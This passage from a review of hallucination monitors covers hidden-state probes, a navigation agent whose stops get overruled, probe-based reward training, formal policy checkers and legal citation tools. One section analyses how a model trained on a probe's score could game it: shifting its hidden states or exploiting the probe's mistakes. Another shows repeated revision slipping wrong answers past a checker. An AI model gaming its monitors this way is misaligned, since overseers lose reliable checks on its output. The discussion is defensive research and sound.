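and the detector multiplies r by g, so a gate near zero makes it ignore the reasoning. Finally, an attention operation compares H with the result, and a classifier predicts whether the direct answer is a hallucination.

The table gives AUCs. HaloScope reads hidden states, and V-STaR evaluates written reasoning.

| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B, math | Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | Llama-2-7B, math |
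|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| HaloScope | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| V-STaR | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Combined detector | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

HaloScope did better on factual questions and V-STaR on mathematics, as expected. The combined detector did best throughout, but it beat the better of the two by only 0.02 to 0.05, with a reported variation of about 0.02. Its main advantage is that a developer would not have to know what kind of question a user will ask. SAPLMA's scores on TriviaQA are well below what other studies got from probes on the same dataset, so better-tuned alternatives might narrow the combined detector's lead.

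It is unclear how much the detector compares the two sources. In the published equations, attention has only one reasoning vector to act on, so that vector gets a weight of 1 whatever H contains. If the code follows these equations, H can influence the result only through the gate. However, a figure shows attention spread over individual words, which suggests that the code differs from the equations.

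The detector learns from labels which patterns in the vectors go with errors, and it never checks a reasoning step by calculation or lookup. Each score requires generating three texts. Song and colleagues did not test what happens when a system acts on the scores.

### Interrupting a solution with a question

Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, tested whether a probe can choose when to interrupt a model that is solving a mathematics problem. A "student" model writes the solution. At certain steps, the system does the following:

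1. The student writes several questions about its partial solution.
2. For each question, a probe reads the student's last-layer hidden states from before and after the question. It predicts the probability that the student will reach the right answer.
3. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the system sends the question with the highest prediction to a "teacher" model.
4. The student rewrites the current step using the teacher's reply.

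In most of the experiments, the teacher was the same model as the student, so the reply contained no outside information.

Luo and colleagues evaluated the probe's predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. It is 0 for perfect predictions and 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The probe's scores ranged from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.121 for the largest. These scores alone are weak evidence that the probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, because if a model is right 85% of the time, a probe that always predicts 85% would score about 0.13.

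In the best version, the system checked the probe only when a separate verifier for mathematical steps gave a low score. It interrupted 539 of 3,839 solutions, and 51% of those would have been wrong without the interruption. When the system checked the probe at regular intervals without the verifier, only 30% of the interrupted solutions would have been wrong. The verifier therefore accounted for much of the system's ability to single out solutions that would have been wrong.

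Even with good selection, the interruptions barely changed overall accuracy. The table groups the 539 solutions by the student's majority answer without an interruption and by whether all five of its sampled answers agreed.

| Majority answer without an interruption | Solutions | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, all five agreed | 28 | +19.3 points |
| Wrong, some disagreed | 249 | +6.1 points |
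| Right, some disagreed | 127 | −0.6 points |
| Right, all five agreed | 135 | −13.8 points |

The 539 interruptions gained about 21 correct answers where the model was wrong and lost about 19 where it was right, for a net gain of roughly one.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a question implies doubt and that the student treats this doubt as a reason to change its answer. The teacher also made few corrections. When neither used extended reasoning on competition problems, the teacher corrected the student in 6% of replies and confirmed the student's work in 25%, as measured by a simple text-matching rule.

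With the selective system, results improved slightly when the largest model taught the smallest. With interruptions at regular intervals, this arrangement did worse than having the small model answer its own questions, so a more capable teacher is not enough if the interruptions come at the wrong time.

### Rejecting a decision to stop

A detector can also control what an agent does. In *Verify then Steer*, Hou, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that follow written directions through simulated buildings using camera images. The agent chooses when to stop, and succeeds if it is within three metres of the goal. Stopping farther away is similar to falsely claiming to have arrived.

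These agents often leave the route and then treat what they see as evidence of progress. In one example, an agent takes a wrong turn because the description "tan couch" is ambiguous. It later stops because its last instruction is to wait outside the house, although it is still indoors.

The monitor reads the hidden state just before each action and keeps a running summary of the route. When the agent proposes to stop, the monitor computes the probability of failure. If that probability is above a threshold, the system cancels the stop and deletes the oldest 40% to 100% of the camera images from the agent's input. An algorithm learns from previous attempts what share to delete. With fewer old images, the agent's attention moves back to earlier instructions.

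The table gives success rates for an agent called NaVIDA on two benchmarks.

| System | R2R-CE | RxR-CE |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| Cancel the stop, keep all images | 63.3% | 59.7% |
| Cancel the stop, delete a random share | 64.7% | 60.3% |
| Cancel the stop, delete a learned share | 67.0% | 63.2% |

Cancelling the stop accounts for only about a third of the gain, so the correction matters more than the warning. The full system also improved two other agents by 3 to 10 points.

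On R2R-CE, the monitor had an AUC of 0.85, a precision of 84% and a recall of 47%. Output confidence had an AUC of 0.52, close to chance. The agent alone would fail on about 710 of the 1,839 routes, and the monitor would catch about 334 of these failures. The success rate rose by the equivalent of 103 routes, a net gain equal to about 31% of the failures caught.

Hou and colleagues used conformal calibration to choose a threshold that would give a false positive rate of 3%. The precision and recall imply actual rates of nearly 6% on R2R-CE and nearly 4% on RxR-CE. The calibration routes came from buildings the agents had seen in training, while the test routes came from new buildings, so the exchangeability assumption probably did not hold.

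### Training on a probe's scores

*Features as Rewards*, from the AI company Goodfire, uses probes to correct a model's answers and also to retrain it. The model is Gemma-3-12B, and the task is Obeso and colleagues' set of questions that call for long, detailed answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled about five million claims in Gemma's answers. It found support for 65%, marked 23% as unsupported, and lacked enough information for the rest. The system works as follows:

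1. A localization probe finds each checkable claim by predicting whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it.
2. A classification probe reads the hidden states across the claim and estimates the probability that it is false. Its AUC was 0.94 on held-out claims. The system acts when the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. In a separate prompt, the model chooses whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short continuation.
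4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, trains the model to write continuations with higher scores.

In one test answer, the model wrote that the European Commission blocked Siemens from buying Alstom's railway signalling business in 2005. The Commission made that decision in 2019. The model then added that it was not aware of such a decision in 2005 and that the user should check the source. Gemini counted this as a successful retraction, but a correction would have had to give the right date.

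Before training, the model maintained 39% of false claims. Only 15% of its attempted corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions succeeded. Because retracting is easier, the researchers capped the reward for a retraction at 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a correction, and aimed for three corrections to every two retractions. The untrained model also checked that each continuation was readable and specific.

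### The parts of the 58% reduction

*Features as Rewards* reports that the full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. The probes also ran during the test, and the model wrote 32 possible responses to each flagged claim. The system chose the most common action and then the response with the highest probe score.

By the paper's counts, the untrained model wrote 17.5 false claims per answer, out of about 64 claims. After training, it wrote 15.8. When the system inserted corrections and retractions into the text during generation, the number fell to 9.6. The monitor caught 5.4 of these, and the model resolved 3.1 of them but also wrongly changed 0.9 true claims per answer. This leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4 errors, 58% fewer than the untrained model made.

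The table gives each part as a percentage of the original 17.5 errors, calculated from the same counts.

| System | Effect of training | Effect of earlier corrections on later text | Errors resolved, minus new ones | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, corrections in the text | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections outside the text | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31% |
| Trained model, corrections in the text | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58% |

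The largest part, 35 points, comes from how earlier corrections affect the rest of the answer. The model may avoid building on an error it has just withdrawn, or it may become more careful in general. It made only about 7% fewer claims, so saying less explains little of the effect. The untrained model gets 26 points this way, so monitoring without retraining is a reasonable first step.

In the full system, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56. The model fixed 22% of the errors the monitor caught and retracted another 36%, for a total of 58%. The system therefore resolved about a third (0.56 × 0.58) of the false claims that the model still wrote.

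Training also taught the model to accept nearly every alarm. Before training, it maintained 29% to 44% of the true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged; afterward, it almost never did. This is unsurprising, since maintaining a claim earned no reward. Accepting alarms did limited harm here because false claims were common. If only one of 60 claims in an answer were false, the monitor would catch it a little over half the time and would wrongly flag about one true claim, which the model would then retract or "correct".

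In about 3% of answers, the insertions disrupted the text. One answer about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States* included a mistaken statement that the model had never heard of the case. The model then repeatedly discussed the case and retracted what it had written.

The researchers spent about $3,818 computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064, or 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data, for which Gemini checked nearly five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 continuations. At the same price per search, the labelling would cost about $58,000, so the saving on a first training run is closer to sixfold. Later runs could reuse the probes. A summary of *Features as Rewards* on Goodfire's website gives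 a cost of about $2,500 for the whole training run, which does not match the paper's figure.

Gemini also graded the final test. If it wrongly rejects some kinds of true claims, the probes may learn the same mistake, and the test would count the resulting mistaken corrections as improvements. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand but do not report how often they agreed with Gemini. Results graded by a different model or by people would be more convincing.

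### Whether training on a score spoils the monitor

Training a model on a probe's score could make the probe useless in two ways. The model might change its hidden states so that they score well while its text stays as bad as before. It might also learn to write text that exploits the probe's mistakes.

*Features as Rewards* guards against the first problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy reads what the model in training has written. Changes to the trained model's own hidden states therefore cannot raise the reward unless the text changes too. The frozen copy does not prevent the second problem, but three results suggest that it was limited:

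- Gemini's grades improved along with the training. With one attempt per claim, the share of caught errors that the model fixed or retracted rose from 17% to 52%.
- The reward probes chose equally good continuations when they read the trained model's hidden states instead of the frozen copy's. The success rate was about 55% either way.
- The monitor still worked on the trained model. When the system left corrections out of the text, recall was 0.62 before training and 0.61 after, while precision went from about 0.90 to 0.88.

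The third result is weaker than it looks because the reward never included the monitor's score, so training did not reward the model for evading the monitor. The second result does come from using probes as rewards, but it was measured after only 360 training steps. The researchers acknowledge that more optimization might change the outcome.

In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used a different reward, based on the model's own written judgements, and the model hallucinated more. Developers who train on probe scores should probably keep at least one monitor out of the reward, then retest that monitor on new labels from a different source.

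### Release policies and unknown claims

A release policy determines what a system does with an answer after checking it. Yu and colleagues classify claims as supported, unsupported or unknown, where unknown means that the available evidence cannot settle the question. Unknown claims "never count as supported", so the release decision treats them like unsupported ones.

Unsupported and unknown claims have separate labels because they call for different next steps. An unsupported claim needs a repair at its source, such as a corrected calculation. An unknown one may need another search, a question to the user or an expert's review. For example, if a system recommends a drug dose without information about the patient, it should ask for that information or refer the case to a clinician. A warning may be enough for a writing error that is easy to undo.

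A strict version of this policy conflicts with an ordinary cascade, which releases a claim without a check if the monitor gives it a low score. Nobody has found evidence for such a claim, and Yu and colleagues stress that a signal for choosing what to check is not itself evidence. A developer must therefore either verify every important claim or accept a measured error rate among the unchecked ones.

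They suggest fixing a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage before the test. If a system releases 6,000 of 10,000 answers and 30 of those are wrong, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 0.5%. These results meet a policy that requires at least 55% coverage and at most 0.6% risk, but would fail if the maximum risk were 0.2%. With only 30 errors, the true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.7%, so a larger test is needed to confirm that the system meets even the first policy. If no threshold meets both requirements, the policy is infeasible with the evidence and resources available.

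Decisions about whether to release an output have longer-lasting effects when the system stores it. Yu and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which three later processes each have a 50% chance of using a stored false claim. Each process that uses the claim has a 20% chance of repairing it first. The expected number of uses without repair is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Raising the chance of repair to 60% halves this to 0.6.

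Safeguards on stored claims can also interfere with each other. Yu and colleagues describe MemClaw, a shared memory service that rejects new entries that closely resemble old ones. A correction often differs from the original error by only a word or a date, so this filter can reject it before a second check for contradictions runs.

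## Case reports on formal checkers and deployed systems

Some verifiers translate an answer into logic and then try to prove that it follows from a set of rules. The proof is reliable, but the translation may not be, because language models do it. Amazon's checker approved only 15% of correct answers in the company's own test. Legal research tools that link their answers to real sources still gave false or unsupported information on 17% to 33% of questions when researchers tested them in 2024. Reports on deployed systems also describe work that benchmarks don't measure, such as the hours people spend correcting rules. Most of these reports lack a suitable comparison group, so they can't establish how many errors the checks prevent.

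### A leave policy in logic

Suppose a company gives parental leave to full-time employees who have worked there for more than 12 months. A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks a chatbot about parental leave, and it replies that the employee is eligible. This example comes from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, the documentation for a checker that Amazon's cloud business sells. The check has three steps:

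1. A language model translates the policy into a rule: if full-time and months > 12, then eligible. This happens once, and a person can inspect and correct the result.
2. Several language models translate the question and answer into the same terms. The question supplies the premises (full-time is true, months = 18) and the answer supplies the claim (eligible is true).
3. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, looks for a case in which the rule and the premises hold but the claim is false. There is none, so the answer is valid.

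An, Bayless and colleagues define the verdicts in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. In the table, M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim.

| Verdict | Logical condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | M, P and not-C cannot hold together | Full-time, 18 months, "You are eligible" |
| Invalid | M, P and C cannot hold together | Full-time, 18 months, "You are not eligible" |
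| Satisfiable | C could be true or false | 18 months, working hours unknown, "You are eligible" |
| Impossible | M and P cannot hold together | An employee who claims to be both full-time and part-time |

The checker also returns a separate verdict if the translations disagree, if the text fits none of the policy's variables, or if the input is too complex.

A rule's wording can change the verdict in ways that are easy to overlook. Suppose the chatbot tells someone with six months of service that they are eligible. The verdict is "satisfiable", even though most people would call the answer wrong, because the rule grants leave to some employees but denies it to nobody. An "invalid" verdict requires a second rule: if eligible, then full-time and months > 12. Everyday English often leaves the second rule unstated, so whoever translates the policy has to decide whether it applies.

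AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees that AI responses adhere to defined business rules". The guarantee covers only the solver's step, and AWS's documentation warns that the translation of questions and answers may contain errors. For example, a model may not convert "2 years" to 24 if the "months" variable is vaguely described. A "valid" verdict also covers only what the variables can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The checker might approve the claim if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

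To reduce translation errors, several models translate the same text and the solver tests whether their translations are logically equivalent. This catches errors that only one model makes, but not those that all of them share. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) reports a different check, tried on two Texas legal codes. A model translates a rule into logic, back into English, and into logic again, and a formal tool compares the two logical versions. Rules that failed this check had 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as rules that passed. But a rule could still pass if the first translation drops an exception and the later ones leave it out too.

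### What the 99% figure measures

The launch announcement, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't name a dataset or define accuracy. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) published the first version of the research paper three months later. The 99% probably refers to what the paper calls soundness:

soundness = 1 − (incorrect answers approved) / (all answers checked)

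An and colleagues tested the checker on 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, with 377 correct answers and 186 incorrect ones. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions. The checker approved an incorrect answer in 10 of those decisions, so its soundness was 99.4%.

Soundness rewards abstention, as An and colleagues acknowledge, because a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. They therefore also report recall, the share of correct answers that the checker approves, which was 14.9% (169 of 1,131). They do not report how many of the other 962 correct answers the checker called wrong and how many it left undecided. If every answer it did not approve is counted as a rejection, the checker's accuracy was 42%, compared with 67% for approving every answer.

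The checker's coverage was about 11%, and its selective risk was 5.6% because 10 of its 179 approvals were wrong. The risk would be lower with a more accurate chatbot: if 95% of the chatbot's answers were correct and the checker approved correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before, the checker would approve about 14% of all answers, and only 0.6% of those would be wrong.

The table compares the checker with some of the alternatives that An and colleagues tested. The last row is hypothetical.

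| Checker | Correct answers approved | Incorrect answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judgements, unanimous | 32.4% | 5.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% | 97.1% |
| MiniCheck | 84.4% | 34.9% | 88.5% |
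| Approve nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With a single translation, the formal checker did about as well as three unanimous judgements from language models. Its higher soundness with three translations may therefore come more from strictness than from logic. A larger panel of judges that all had to agree might also reach 99%, but the paper doesn't test one.

The test set also limits what we can conclude from the 99.4%. An and colleagues made most of the incorrect answers by mechanical edits, such as removing a condition or changing a yes to a no, and they note that real chatbot errors may look different. Because each pair appears three times, the 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four pairs.

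Formal checking seems useful when an answer depends on several interacting rules. In one of the paper's examples, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot replies that this is not enough. The usual senior price is $35.75 with tax, but buying $15 of park credit for $9 brings the total down to about $35.34, even though it reduces the senior discount. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, both now old, approved the chatbot's answer. The solver found the credit option and returned "satisfiable", along with one case in which the visitor could enter and one in which they could not.

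### Revising answers and maintaining rules

Low recall matters less if the chatbot can use the checker's feedback to fix its answer. An and colleagues tried this with policies from six businesses. The checker approved 9% of answers at first and 46% after a language model had revised the rejected ones up to three times. These percentages are based on the checker's own judgments, so they do not show how many of the revised answers were correct.

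Repeated revision also gives a model several chances to find wording that gets a wrong answer approved. The main test set includes 14 questions that people had marked as unanswerable from the source document, which allows a small check of this. After up to 10 revisions, the formal checker had approved an answer to one of them, the panel of three language-model judgements had approved answers to nine, and three other judging methods had approved answers to all 14. Part of this difference also comes from the formal checker being stricter overall. By then, it had approved 24% of all answers, while the panel had approved 78%.

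In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, An and colleagues found that having a person correct the automatically translated rules raised recall from 25% to 45% on 62 test items and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. Because only 18 of the items were incorrect, the true rate of wrong approvals could still plausibly be as high as about 15%. The researchers had also used some of the tests while correcting the rules and held out only about a third.

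The corrections took several hours. Some fixed conflicts between a general rule and a later exception. For example, the policy denies refunds to anyone who did not take a flight that operated, but later allows them for passengers the airline refused to board. The automatic translation kept both rules without linking them, so the checker labeled a correct answer about denied boarding "impossible". Other problems came from the policy itself. It offers a possible refund for a five-hour delay but does not specify whether passengers who still took the flight qualify, and only the airline can clarify this.

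Larger documents need much more work. The system extracted 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. Inspecting every rule by hand gives the strongest assurance but is difficult at this scale. When a policy changes, someone also has to update the rules and repeat the tests, although AWS lets customers save and rerun tests.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, and every revision requires another check. The service accepts only English and can't check an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. It returns a verdict but doesn't block answers, so the customer has to build the control module.

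### HAIMEDA

Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe HAIMEDA, a system that checks a language model's input and output. They developed it with a German expert who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers and courts. Confidentiality rules prevent the expert from sending case files to an outside company, so the system runs an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a local computer.

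Before the model writes a chapter, logical rules check whether the input contains enough information. For a description of the damage, one rule is

(device type ∧ serial number ∧ category) ∨ (category ∧ damage description ∧ party)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and "party" is a person or organization involved in the case. If the serial number is missing, the second combination can still be enough. If both are incomplete, the system does not generate the text, because the model might invent the missing details. Another rule requires a failure mode and a risk category whenever the input contains a safety-critical term.

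After generation, HAIMEDA compares the draft with the input to find unsupported additions and missing information. It checks dates, numbers and identifiers by pattern matching, which can identify 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. For whole statements, it combines five similarity measures, some based on shared words and others on text vectors.

Sigloch and Benzmüller planted errors in text from real reports and ran each component 100 times. The input check caught every missing requirement. The output checks gave the following results:

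| Type of content | Invented content caught | Missing content caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

The 83% is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report a false positive rate, although the tests included correct statements. The 83% is also lower than one might expect from exact matching, probably because the system must find and extract a detail before it can compare it.

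The expert completed three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it to compare working times. Total time was 30% lower with HAIMEDA. Writing time fell by half and research time by a third, but the final review took twice as long. A benchmark would not have shown this shift from writing to checking. Three reports per group are too few for a reliable estimate, and one person's habits may not be typical.

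The comparison also can't separate the effect of the checks from that of the language model, because the expert worked either with the whole system or without it. A third group of reports, written with the model but without the checks, would show whether the checks reduced errors or review time. Sigloch and Benzmüller also did not measure how many errors remained in the finished reports.

The input rules are probably the part of HAIMEDA most worth copying. They take less than 20 milliseconds, while the statement check takes 16.6 seconds per chapter, and they can prevent invented details rather than detect them later.

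HAIMEDA and Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks do not read the generator's hidden states, so these cases provide no evidence about internal-state monitors in products. Goodfire's correction system uses hidden states, but its published results come from a research experiment. Checking only text helps Amazon because customers can also apply its service to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google.

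### Legal research tools

Legal research tools search a database of cases and statutes, give the results to a language model, and link its answer to the sources. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these tools between March and May 2024 on just over 200 preregistered questions. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. They counted refusals and answers without proper citations as incomplete.

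| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% | Just under half |

The last column is calculated from the others. It matters most for Ask Practical Law AI, whose overall hallucination rate looks low mainly because it seldom gave a complete answer. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

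LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This claim can be literally true even if the answer is wrong, because a working link shows only that the source exists. Westlaw's tool, for instance, cited a real Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court decided.

One of Westlaw's safeguards may have made errors harder to find. The tool sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that it wrote the statement first and then suppressed citations that Westlaw's database had flagged as bad law. If so, the safeguard left the false claim in place but removed the citation, which was the reader's best clue to the error.

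These results are now old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study does not cover Lexis' Protégé, released in January 2025, or Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks and cover few products, while the field changes quickly.

In a more recent test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, lawyers and four AI products answered 200 legal research questions in July 2025, and evaluators graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The three specialist legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT scored 80%, and the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, scored 71%, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The specialist products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT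 on the quality of their sources, so access to a legal database seems to have improved citations more than accuracy.

Answers could lose points just for being incomplete, so the test does not measure the hallucination rate. The choice of products may also have made the results look better, since vendors could withdraw before publication, and LawNext reports that vLex did. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. Vals AI also has a business relationship with at least one participant.

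### Checking citations in court filings

Courts increasingly receive filings that cite invented cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. It also describes a federal court's October 2026 review of filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI could find errors in legal citations. They collected 1,300 short legal texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contained an error. Most of the texts were excerpts from real appeal briefs, and the researchers inserted errors into half of those excerpts. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search legal databases, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%.

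If both figures cover all the citations together, they imply a precision of about 41%. The agent would then have flagged roughly 1,350 of the 3,392 correct citations, a false positive rate of 40%. Some of these flags may have been justified, because the agent found several mistakes in the original briefs. Others may reflect limited access to court decisions and page numbers. The agent caught only 53% of wrong page references and needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt.

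Precision could be much lower in practice because the test contained an unusually large share of errors. Liu and colleagues also asked eight generations of ChatGPT models to draft legal documents. GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.6% of its citations, compared with 1.2% for the best GPT-4o release from 2024. If a checker with the same recall and false positive rate reviewed GPT-5.1's citations, about one flag in eight would be correct. Even so, a lawyer could quickly dismiss a false alarm by opening the case, while an invented citation can lead to a fine.

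The tracker can't show whether citation checkers help or whether legal tools are getting worse. It counts failures that someone noticed, but not how many filings used AI or how many a checker corrected in time. The total can rise because more people use AI or because courts look more carefully. A trial could measure how many errors a citation checker prevents and how much time it takes by randomly assigning some lawyers to use one and having experts review everyone's filings.
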